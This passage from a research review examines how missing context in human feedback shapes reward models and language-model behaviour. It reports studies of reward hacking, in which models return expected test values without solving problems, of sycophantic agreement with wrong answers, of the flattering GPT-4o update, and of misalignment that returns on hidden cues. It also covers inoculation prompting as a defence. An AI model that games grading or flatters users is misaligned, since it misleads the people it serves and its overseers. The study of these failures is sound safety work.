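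None of these experiments tested rater labels, because the models learned to imitate complete answers. The request that mentioned the class was also in the prompt, and ordinary preference datasets keep the prompt. In a closer test, the raters' guidelines would say that the code was for a security course, and raters would choose insecure code for that reason. Researchers could then train one model on those choices with the guideline included and another on the same choices without it.

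### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

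Even a small change in the weight on clicks could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the click reward scores the flattering answer three points higher. If clicks count for 20% of the total, the honest answer leads by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. These numbers are invented because OpenAI didn't publish its weights.

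A person who receives praise for a bad business plan may click thumbs-up long before losing any money. OpenAI accepted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its tests had a similar weakness. Before the release, OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users, and their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage all looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process.

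This is only weak evidence that missing context caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with the click reward removed. It called its explanation an "early assessment". More context might not have helped, because some users may sincerely want flattery and a developer would still have to decide whether to provide it.

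### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's second case concerns the word "goblin", which appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which makes mentions about 78 times as frequent per response as in ChatGPT's other answers. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward meant to encourage the personality tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

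OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, so the language model could in principle have learned to mention goblins only in that setting. But as mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if mentions under the prompt doubled from 100 to 200 per 10,000 answers, those without it might have doubled from 1 to 2. This is fairly good evidence that the reward spread the habit, though OpenAI tracked the two rates together and didn't report a matching run without the reward. It isn't evidence that missing context caused the spread, because the model had the relevant context whenever the reward was applied.

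The habit may also have spread because developers often reuse a model's answers to train later models. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's training data. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. If OpenAI stored answers written for the Nerdy personality without the personality's instructions, that context would be lost, and a later model would learn them as ordinary answers. OpenAI didn't report whether the examples kept their instructions, and it didn't measure how much of the increase came from reuse.

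A similar problem can arise when developers combine data collected for different purposes. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), models learned to reject true statements because of examples meant to teach them to reject false ones. Removing those examples or adding ones that accepted true statements reduced the problem. This is good evidence that the original examples caused it, though they weren't rater labels.

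Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the goblin habit in small models. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote answers under a prompt that told it to be a playful mentor and always mention goblins. The researchers then trained models on these answers, each with one fixed system prompt, and tested them with that prompt and others. After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. After training with a prompt from the Nerdy personality, about a playful AI mentor, the habit appeared mostly under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a habit spreads further when the training prompt makes the model behave much as it does by default.

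Earlier training also affected how far the habit spread. When the researchers taught it under three different prompts, it appeared in only 0.4% of answers to other prompts. When they first taught it with no system prompt and then repeated the three-prompt training, it appeared in 68.0%. The first stage alone had produced 46.4%, so the second added about 22 percentage points on prompts it had not used. This might help to explain OpenAI's case, since ChatGPT already had a mild goblin habit before the company noticed the link with the Nerdy personality.

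These models learned from example answers, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning. But Zhao and colleagues also found broad transfer with reinforcement learning, on coding problems with a loophole in the grading. The model learned to cheat under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. It cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a different prompt that told it not to cheat. A model can therefore receive the context during training and still carry the behaviour into other settings.

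### Causal strength of the findings

The grades in this table apply to small and medium-sized differences in training setup, and none shows how large the effect is in a current commercial model.

| Finding | What changed between the models | Preference labels? | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobalczyk and van der Schaar: linking criteria to prompt types hurts accuracy on new combinations | How often the criterion fitted the prompt | Yes, partly from GPT-3.5 | Strong for the effect of the data mix; withholding context untested |
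| Zhang and colleagues: scores hide disagreement | The training method and use of votes | Yes | Strong for scores; weak for later behaviour |
| Insecure code: a stated purpose limits broad misbehaviour | The user's request | No | Strong, though it varies by model |
| GPT-4o: click data contributed to sycophancy | Several things at once | Yes, users' clicks | Weak |
| Goblins: the reward spread a habit beyond its prompt | The amount of training | Unknown | Moderate; no context was missing |
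| Goblins: reusing outputs spread it further | Several things at once | No | Weak |

### When missing context may do little harm

The strongest evidence against worse generalisation is that reward models tolerate a lot of random noise in their labels. Wu found that randomly reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Jha found that replacing experts with crowdworkers left the ranking of all six models unchanged. And if new users resemble the people in the training data, a model that learned the average preference will usually suit both groups about equally well.

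But the overall result can stay stable even when a model does worse on a small group of pairs. Suppose 90% of the pairs in a test set are consistent, and we use it to compare two of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's simple models. The one trained on an even mix would score 60.8%, and the one trained only on consistent pairs would score 63.2%. A developer would choose the second, although it is about five percentage points worse on the other 10% of pairs. To notice this, the developer would have to score the two kinds of pair separately, which requires a record of the criterion used for each label.

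## Can a reward model use the context if it is given?

Recording the criterion, the user or the rater behind a label helps training only if a reward model's scores change in the right way when it receives that information. Pitis and colleagues, who argued that many preference labels depend on unstated circumstances, divide the task into two steps: the system gets the context, which is either supplied or guessed from the prompt, and then scores the responses for that context. For the question about a three-year-old's paracetamol dose, it would work out whether the reader is likely to be a parent or a nurse before comparing the two answers.

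### Scoring errors and guessing errors

The system can make a mistake at either step, and Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates the two. As before, $\Delta_z$ is how much better the first response is than the second for a user of type $z$, and $p_z$ is the probability that such a user wrote the prompt. A hat marks the system's estimate. If the true preference and the estimate both average over user types, the error is

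$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\sum_z p_z\Delta_z-\sum_z \hat p_z\hat\Delta_z$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_z p_z\hat\Delta_z$ and regrouping the terms gives

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\sum_z p_z\big(\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z\big)+\sum_z \hat\Delta_z\big(p_z-\hat p_z\big)$$

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\big|\Delta-\hat\Delta\big|\le\sum_z p_z\big|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z\big|+\sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p_z-\hat p_z\big|$$

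The first sum on the right is the scoring error within each context, weighted by how common the context is. The second is the error in guessing the context, which matters more when the system gives the responses very different scores.

Suppose again that the answer with the warnings is three units better for parents and two units worse for nurses, and that 80% of the people asking are parents. The true average difference is then two units in its favor.

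| Mistake | Estimated difference | Scoring error | Guessing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system thinks the answer is only 2.5 units better for parents | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The system thinks half of the users are parents | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.35 |

In the last row, both errors lower the estimate, so they add up to the shortfall of 1.75. If the system had overrated the answer for parents, the errors would partly cancel and the actual error would be smaller than the bound.

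For a single user in context $c$, whom the system takes to be in context $\hat c$, the bound becomes

$$\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c\big|+\big|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|$$

If the system mistakes a nurse for a parent, the second term is the gap between its estimates for parents and for nurses. When both want the same answer to a question, that gap is zero and the wrong guess does no harm.

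The bound doesn't prove that two steps are more accurate than one, because a more detailed context can just move the difficulty from scoring to guessing. With no context, all the error is in the scoring. If the context is "the first response is better", scoring is trivial, but the context is as hard to guess as the preference itself. Pitis and colleagues hope for a context between these extremes, such as a user profile that is fairly easy to infer and applies to many prompts. This would work only if reward models can score accurately once they have the context.

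### The pineapple essay

A reward model can do well on an ordinary dataset without using the context, because one response is often better in most contexts. Pitis and colleagues therefore built a dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), in which every pair of responses appears under two contexts that call for opposite choices.

One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response discusses vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s, while the second discusses sales and supply chains. The first is correct if the criterion is nutritional facts and history, and the second if it is the economic impact on the food industry. Another version of the dataset replaces the criterion with a scenario, in which a student is writing the essay either for a nutrition class or for a business studies competition, and the model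 has to infer what the essay should cover.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts and responses and chose the correct answers. In a check of 100 examples from each version, people agreed with 97% of the answers for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The researchers then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter reward model on RPR and some ordinary preference data. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model and the original chose the correct response in 2024, without and with the context.

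| Test data | Starting model, without → with | Tuned model, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| RPR, criteria | 51.0% → 86.7% | 51.1% → 98.5% |
| RPR, scenarios | 51.0% → 74.9% | 51.1% → 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6% → 67.9% | 51.7% → 78.7% |
| HHH (Anthropic) | 89.1% → 90.5% | 88.7% → 91.9% |
| RewardBench | 81.8% → 83.3% | 83.8% → 87.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.6% → 79.3% | 77.2% → 78.1% |

Without context, accuracy on RPR has to be close to 50% because each pair has opposite answers in its two contexts. The tuned model scored 98.5% and 96.2% on new prompts, but GPT-4 Turbo produced those prompts in the same way as the training examples. Multifaceted Bench is a better test of whether the skill carries over, since other researchers created it and its pairs also depend on context. The tuned model beat the starting model there by almost 11 percentage points.

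On the last three datasets, context improved the tuned model's accuracy by only 0.9 to 3.3 points. Their labels mostly reflect general quality, so context had less to add. Chatbot Arena doesn't record context, so GPT-4 had to guess one from the prompt and the responses. When GPT-4 could also see which response the user had chosen, the tuned model's accuracy rose to 90.9%, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the choice the model is supposed to predict.

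The researchers also told models to look for bad examples and rate poor responses higher. A model that followed this instruction would disagree with most of the original labels. Llama 3 8B Instruct still agreed with 86.5% of them on one dataset, only slightly less than the 88.3% it agreed with when given no instruction. The tuned model agreed with 29.3% on that dataset but 51.8% on Chatbot Arena, so training on reversed pairs only partly taught it to follow unusual instructions like this one.

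### Profiles inferred from past choices

Users rarely state a criterion for each question, so Pitis and colleagues tested whether one profile could help with many prompts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote profiles of five imaginary users and relabelled the RPR test pairs to match each user's preferences. It also inferred new profiles from small samples of each user's choices, and the tuned reward model used these inferred profiles to predict the user's choices on the test pairs.

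| Information about the user | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| True profile | 80.3% |

A profile inferred from 32 choices brought 85% of the improvement that the true profile did, but the benefit varied a lot between users. Without a profile, the model correctly predicted only 31.3% of the third user's choices, because its default preferences were nearly the opposite of that user's. The inferred profile raised this to 76.4%. For the fifth user, the inferred profile raised accuracy only from 53.0% to 60.5%.

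The users were synthetic, and the same language model wrote their profiles, made their choices and inferred profiles from those choices. Real people are less consistent, as the repeated ratings in PRISM showed, so inferring a profile this useful might take many more choices.

### Principles, rubrics and long profiles

More recent reward models accept written instructions about what to reward. A common form is a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a 2026 survey, gives the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

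$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)$$

where $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. A developer could change the weights for a different type of user without collecting new labels.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to rank responses by any principle it receives, such as a preference for concise language without jargon. On 50 principles that weren't in its training data, it ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, but it had an advantage because it was one of four language models that helped set the correct rankings. Three ordinary reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%. A version of the new model that never received the principles still scored 67.4%, so the principles added 14.5 points.

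Yu and colleagues also tested the model on pairs of answers, one short and correct, the other longer and wrong. Given a principle that put factual accuracy above length and style, it chose the correct answer 84.4% of the time, compared with 35% to 56% for ordinary reward models. However, the language model it was based on already scored 74.4%, so training on principles accounts for only ten points of the difference.

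The training data for this model were synthetic. *RLBFF* (2025) instead takes yes-or-no principles, such as whether a response avoids repetition, from human feedback. Its test of how well models follow such principles includes only judgements on which all three annotators agreed. This removes some labelling errors, but also any cases where people interpreted a principle differently.

A user profile is harder to apply than a principle because most of it has nothing to do with the question. For *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) created profiles with about 200 statements of a person's values, taken from the World Values Survey, and four statements about preferred style. The best of six models chose the response that suited the user about 75% of the time with the full profile, compared with 42% without one. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. The researchers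 had selected conversations that GPT-4.1 could judge perfectly with those statements, so the 99% is partly a result of the design, but the drop to 75% suggests that the models struggled to find the relevant statements in a full profile. When a user's values and preferred style favoured different responses, the models chose the one in the preferred style far more often. These were 2025 models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones may do better.

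Adding a user's history can even make an ordinary reward model less accurate. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of generally good answers, only one of which met a particular user's criteria. They left the user's history out of their main test because ordinary reward models had not been trained on such input and were less accurate with it. Without the history, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% on one of the three subject areas. Since the model had no history to use, that figure measures how often it correctly predicts what a user wants from general preferences.

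### Swapping a user's past choices

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested more directly whether reward models learn from a user's past choices. They gave models a simulated user's earlier comparisons, with the responses marked as chosen or rejected, and then swapped the marks. The swapped history describes a user with the opposite preferences, but only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed.

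The models made some use of the history. On one dataset, including it raised a model's accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new examples was only 53%. The researchers suspect that the model relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before, instead of learning which kind of response the user preferred.

Their alternative method stores each past choice in a small set of the model's weights, $W$. Let $k^+$ and $k^-$ be vectors that represent the chosen and rejected responses inside the model. Each choice then updates the weights by

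$$W \leftarrow W+\eta\,v\,(k^+-k^-)^\top$$

where $v$ is a direction associated with higher reward and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. Swapping the marks exchanges $k^+$ and $k^-$, which reverses the update. In a simplified one-block model, the effect on the score gap between two new responses also reverses exactly. If response A leads by 0.5 points before the update and the history adds 2, A leads by 2.5. With the marks swapped, A trails by 1.5 and the prediction changes. If A had led by 3 points at the start, it would still lead by 1 after the swap, so a model can take the history into account without changing every prediction.

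With this method, 78% of the correct predictions changed after the swap, and accuracy on new examples from the same dataset rose from 53% to 75%. The same model improved less on two other datasets, by 3.5 and 10 points. The models had only 0.5 billion and one billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how often the largest current models make the same mistake.

### Rater identity and demographic group

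If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can give the model a code identifying the rater, demographic facts such as age and education, or both. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) used both to predict how every rater in a dataset would label a new comment. If a developer asks for a jury of six men and six women, the system repeatedly fills the seats with matching raters and combines their predicted votes. REALM also learns about individual raters, but only to decide how far to trust them.

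Gordon and colleagues modeled individual jurors so that their system wouldn't treat everyone in a group as having the same opinion. The system's average error in predicting a juror's judgment was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for identifying toxic comments, and their juries changed 14% of the classifications.

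In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of input by training Llama 3 8B, with the same type of output layer as a reward model, on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. The ratings covered the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment of texts.

| Information added to the text | New texts, familiar raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and education | Small gain | Almost no gain |
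| Rater's ID | Much larger gain | Almost no gain |
| Both | About the same as the ID alone | Almost no gain |

Demographic facts, unlike an ID, should help with someone the model has never encountered if people in the same group rate texts alike. But the small gain from these facts for familiar raters came mostly from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model apparently used the facts to recognise individuals and learned little about how groups differ. This is strong evidence against using these four attributes to predict individual ratings, though all the raters were in the United States.

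Other results are more favourable to demographics. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found that combinations of attributes contributed substantially to explaining differences between raters. But a more detailed combination is more likely to identify one person, so tests on new raters are the most informative.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer an explanation for the mixed evidence. When a model estimates the average judgement of $n$ people, its expected squared error is

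$$\text{model's own error}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variation between people that demographics can't explain. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 0.20 and demographic information cuts the model's own error from 0.02 to 0.01. For one person the total falls from 0.22 to 0.21, or by 5%. For the average of 50 people it falls from 0.024 to 0.014, or by 42%.

In experiments on three datasets of offensiveness ratings, when trained models received a rater's demographics and reasoned about them, their accuracy on individual ratings fell slightly, from 58.3% to 56.5%. But the squared error of their population estimates also fell, from 0.120 to 0.075.

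Some of that improvement may have little to do with knowledge of demographic groups. Suppose 30% of people find a post offensive, and a model without demographics predicts "not offensive" for everyone, so its population estimate is 0%. Any input that makes its predictions vary between raters could bring the estimate closer to 30%, even if the model picks the wrong people. Giving the model randomly shuffled demographic profiles would help to show how much of the improvement comes from this variation alone.

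People's judgements of separate qualities are also hard to replace with someone else's. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, used MultiPref's ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They picked a winner only if one response was at least as good on all three and better on at least one. This winner contradicted a rater's overall preference in 0.6% of cases when it was based on that rater's own ratings of the three qualities, and in 28.8% when it was based on the average ratings of the other three raters. Using a single other rater's scores gave a similar gap, so averaging wasn't the cause. The 0.6% is low partly because people make their overall choice match the ratings they have just given, but the 28.8% shows how much a developer can lose by treating raters as interchangeable.

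### Stereotypes and flattery

A reward model that relies on demographic groups will often be wrong about individuals. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' data, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

Income is relevant in the college-aid example for a different reason, because it affects whether a student can get a Pell Grant. Using a student's income to decide whether to mention the grant relies on the programme's rules, while using it to choose simpler vocabulary would rely on a stereotype.

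A model that knows a user's opinions may also learn to reward agreement with them. *EVALUESTEER* counts a response as correct if its position matches the user's values, which makes sense for a question about how important family is. But the World Values Survey also includes questions that are partly factual, such as whether immigrants increase crime rates. A reward model that favoured agreement on such questions would train a chatbot to tell people what they already believe. Ghate and colleagues also warn that someone could use the same techniques to push users towards an ideology. One precaution would be to use the profile only when scoring qualities such as length and vocabulary, and not when scoring accuracy, since facts such as the safe dose of paracetamol for a child are the same whether a parent or a nurse asks.

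Even a harmless preference can be a poor guide in some situations. *PairPref* (2026) had eight language models answer questions in pairs of situations where a user's known preference suited only one. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. In one case, a model told a user who liked pour-over coffee to skip the available urn coffee and visit another shop later. When the models only had to choose between replies, which is closer to a reward model's task, they got both situations right in 24% to 66% of pairs.

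### Guessing a context that nobody supplied

A rubric may list criteria without saying which matters most. If one answer about paracetamol is safer and another is shorter, the safer one wins by 0.7 to 0.3 when safety has a weight of 0.7 and brevity 0.3, and the shorter one wins by the same margin when the weights are swapped. A judge that picks a winner without knowing the weights has to assume which criterion matters more to the user.

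Pan and colleagues tested this with GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, on 200 pairs where each response was better on at least one criterion. The model judged each pair in both orders. It picked a winner in 176 of the 400 judgements, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The researchers then told it to pick a winner only if one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. With this instruction, it picked no winners on these pairs and still judged all 400 control comparisons correctly. The required answer format also changed, so the new instruction may not account for the whole difference.

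The rule worked less well when the model's ratings on individual criteria differed from people's. In a small set of MultiPref pairs, all four raters agreed that each response was better in some respect. GPT-6.1 Sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 judgements because its own ratings showed no such conflict. Better information about the trade-off wouldn't correct these scoring errors.

Developers can try to infer the missing trade-offs from a person's earlier choices. Pan and colleagues did this for MultiPref's raters, using up to four choices from each, which let them pick a winner in 110 more comparisons. Among those where the rater had a clear preference, 15.1% of the picks were wrong, compared with 0.7% in comparisons where one response won without any trade-off. If a system marked the scores that depended on inferred context, developers could check those first.

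## Can the language model be told how its feedback was produced?

Developers can also give the context to the language model by adding a description of how the feedback was produced to each training example. For the lisinopril question, the training prompt might include the sentence "A rater with no medical training will judge this answer in three minutes." After training, developers would replace it with "A pharmacist will check this answer against the prescribing information." If the model has learned to fit its answers to the judge described in the prompt, it might give a more careful answer for the pharmacist, even if no pharmacist rated answers during training.

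### Control codes and tagged pretraining

Researchers were labelling training text before chatbots became common. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) mentions two earlier examples. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues trained a language model on text that began with control codes, short tags for properties such as the source of a passage. A user could then ask for a certain kind of text by starting the prompt with its tag. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues tagged pretraining text as good or bad, so the model could learn from both and a developer could later ask for the good kind.

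Both methods need examples of the text the developer wants. A developer whose raters were all hurried has no examples labeled "careful", so the model would have to work out what careful feedback would reward.

### Evaluation-conditioned training

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can be told how its feedback was produced. They argue that developers will find it easier to describe their feedback accurately than to give feedback that reflects what they want.

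Harris and colleagues' first test used slanted political writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers from four editorial positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. It argued well for claims that suited the position and badly for claims that didn't. The researchers then trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 6,300 of these answers. One version had no labels, one had a label describing the position behind each answer, and one had the same labels shuffled.

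At test time, the label described an unbiased perspective that treats all political views with equal rigour. No training example had carried this label. The models answered 1,350 pairs of prompts, with each pair approaching a topic from opposite sides, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were even-handed.

The second test measured sycophancy as agreement with wrong answers. A simulated user gave an answer to a one-digit addition problem, which was wrong half the time, and Qwen2.5-7B had to reply that it was correct or incorrect. The reward depended on $s$, the imaginary evaluator's suggestibility:

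| User's answer | Reward for "You are correct" | Reward for "You are incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The larger of 1 and $s$ | 0 |
| Wrong | $s$ | 1 |

During training, $s$ varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the label expressed it as a percentage of 1.5, from 33% to 100%. Agreeing with a wrong answer earns more reward than correcting it when $s$ is 1.5, and half as much when $s$ is 0.5. Because $s$ averages 1, a model without the label earns the same reward on average whether it corrects wrong answers or accepts them. At test time, the label was set to 0% suggestibility.

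| Measure | Before training | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics: even-handed pairs | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Politics: refusals | 8.7% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Addition: agreement with wrong answers | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Addition: accuracy | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

The agreement rates are evidently percentages of all questions, because the first rate and the accuracy below it add up to 100%. Only half of the users' answers were wrong, so a rate of 47.9% means that the model accepted nearly all of the wrong answers.

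The shuffled labels didn't help, so extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that the labels have to match the feedback. But shuffling also teaches a model that labels are useless, so the control can't show whether the correct labels taught the model something new or only preserved its ability to follow instructions. The original Llama model was even-handed in 82.0% of pairs when it received the unbiased label. Training on slanted answers without labels lowered that figure by about 32 points, and including the correct labels made the drop 15 points smaller.

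The addition test has a different weakness. Half of the training labels stood for values of $s$ below 1, where correcting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it. To do well at 0%, the model only had to extend a rule it had learned between 33% and 67%. Neither test covers the hardest case, in which all the feedback rewards the wrong behaviour and the model doesn't already behave well without training.

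The results also varied between runs. In the addition test, three of the nine runs with correct labels failed to overcome the model's original sycophancy. If those three stayed near 47%, the other six averaged about 9%. Harris and colleagues tested each model every 50 steps at a suggestibility of 0.25, which was outside the training range, and used the results to choose which version to keep. A developer without trusted feedback couldn't choose this way. In the political test, the judge and the writer of the training answers came from the same family of models, and Harris and colleagues treat the scores as evidence only of the effect's direction. Both tests used small models and single replies, and Harris and colleagues call them proofs of concept.

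### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting requires less extrapolation. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then removes the instruction after training. The model should learn to behave that way only when asked. Two groups developed the method independently in 2025.

Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment with Spanish and capital letters on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often each version later used one habit without the other when the prompt asked for a helpful and concise assistant.

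| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always speak in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The instruction determined which habit disappeared, so Riché and Warncke's finding that any fixed training prompt can suppress a trait doesn't explain this pattern. That effect would have weakened both habits. The wanted habit was less reliable under a slightly different prompt, though. Without the request to be concise, the model in the second row wrote English in capitals only 35% of the time.

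Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model on programs that passed the one test in the prompt by returning the expected value, without solving the problem. They checked the model's new programs against that test and two hidden ones. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model became better at solving the problems than before training, averaged over five training runs, even though every program in the training data was a hack. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse.

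They also found that a prompt usually inoculates better if it strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings. A simplified formula from their appendix explains why. Let $t_0$ be how often the untrained model shows a trait under ordinary prompts, $t_s$ how often it does so under the inoculation prompt, and $t^*$ how often it will do so under that prompt after training. The predicted rate under ordinary prompts after training is

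$$t_0 + k\,(t^* - t_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over from one prompt to the other. Suppose the model hacks 10% of the time at first and training would raise this to 90%. If the inoculation prompt already makes it hack 70% of the time, and $k$ is 1, the rate under ordinary prompts rises only to $10 + (90 - 70) = 30\%$. A prompt that has no effect at first leaves the final rate at 90%. In a separate test with traits such as brevity and confidence, Wichers and colleagues found that $k$ was usually close to 1.

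An instruction's wording can matter in ways that are hard to predict. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in commercial training. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning. That figure is the reduction in the wider misbehaviour that hacking causes, not in hacking itself. Africa and Holmes add that Anthropic used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

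### Limits of inoculation

Inoculation can work in reinforcement learning, but a developer can't assume that it will. The setting is harder than training on fixed answers because the model writes its own answers, so an instruction to cheat can lead it to try more ways of cheating, which the reward then reinforces. In the coding tasks where Zhao and colleagues observed cheating in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt, inoculation left it at 23% to 45%, depending on the test prompt, and some of these rates varied widely between runs. By contrast, *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that exploited a loophole almost every time with the inoculation instruction and almost never after it was removed.

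The method can also suppress traits the developer wants. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction to be playful. The model didn't become playful under ordinary prompts, but it didn't become empathetic either. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the instruction had already produced much of the empathy that training was supposed to add ($t_s$ in the formula was high for both traits).

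Unwanted traits can return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on three datasets, including insecure code and obvious lies. It prevented misalignment on ordinary questions each time, but the misalignment returned when the prompt contained the original instruction, a harmless instruction with a similar form, or one with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues also found that the prompt "You write secure code" made some models trained on insecure code give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects.

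Dubiński and colleagues found less of this when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning, but neither feature eliminated it. Reinforcement learning at AI companies often has both features, so the problem may be milder there.

Models can also learn such conditions without any added instruction. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A safety test that contains none of the cues from training can miss this behaviour.

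### Stratified inoculation

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) propose stratified inoculation in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. The method leaves the instruction out of a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. These made up 5% of the data in the main tests, and the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of the training run. The clean examples had varied prompts, including neutral ones, irrelevant facts about subjects such as honey, and instructions not to show the unwanted trait. All the other examples came with the inoculation prompt.

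The researchers tested six pairs of traits, such as technical vocabulary combined with harmful financial advice. In all six, the models showed the unwanted trait less often than after ordinary inoculation when the prompt didn't ask for it. They also kept more of the wanted trait on average. Repeating the clean examples doesn't fully explain these gains, because ordinary inoculation did worse even when the researchers repeated the same examples as often.

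Mistakenly putting a bad example in the clean set noticeably increased the unwanted behaviour, while leaving a clean example among the inoculated ones made little difference. A developer applying the method to human feedback should therefore prefer a small set of carefully checked judgements to a larger set of doubtful ones. However, Dymkiewicz and colleagues created both kinds of example themselves, so they didn't have to find clean ones in messy data.

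After stratified inoculation, anyone can still trigger the unwanted behaviour by typing the inoculation instruction. Africa and Holmes trained Qwen3.6-27B on programs that returned the expected test value without solving the problem. The model did this on 96.3% of new problems after ordinary training and 4.9% after stratified inoculation. But when the prompt contained the inoculation instruction or a close variant, the rate after stratified inoculation was 75.6%, compared with 31.5% for the untrained model.

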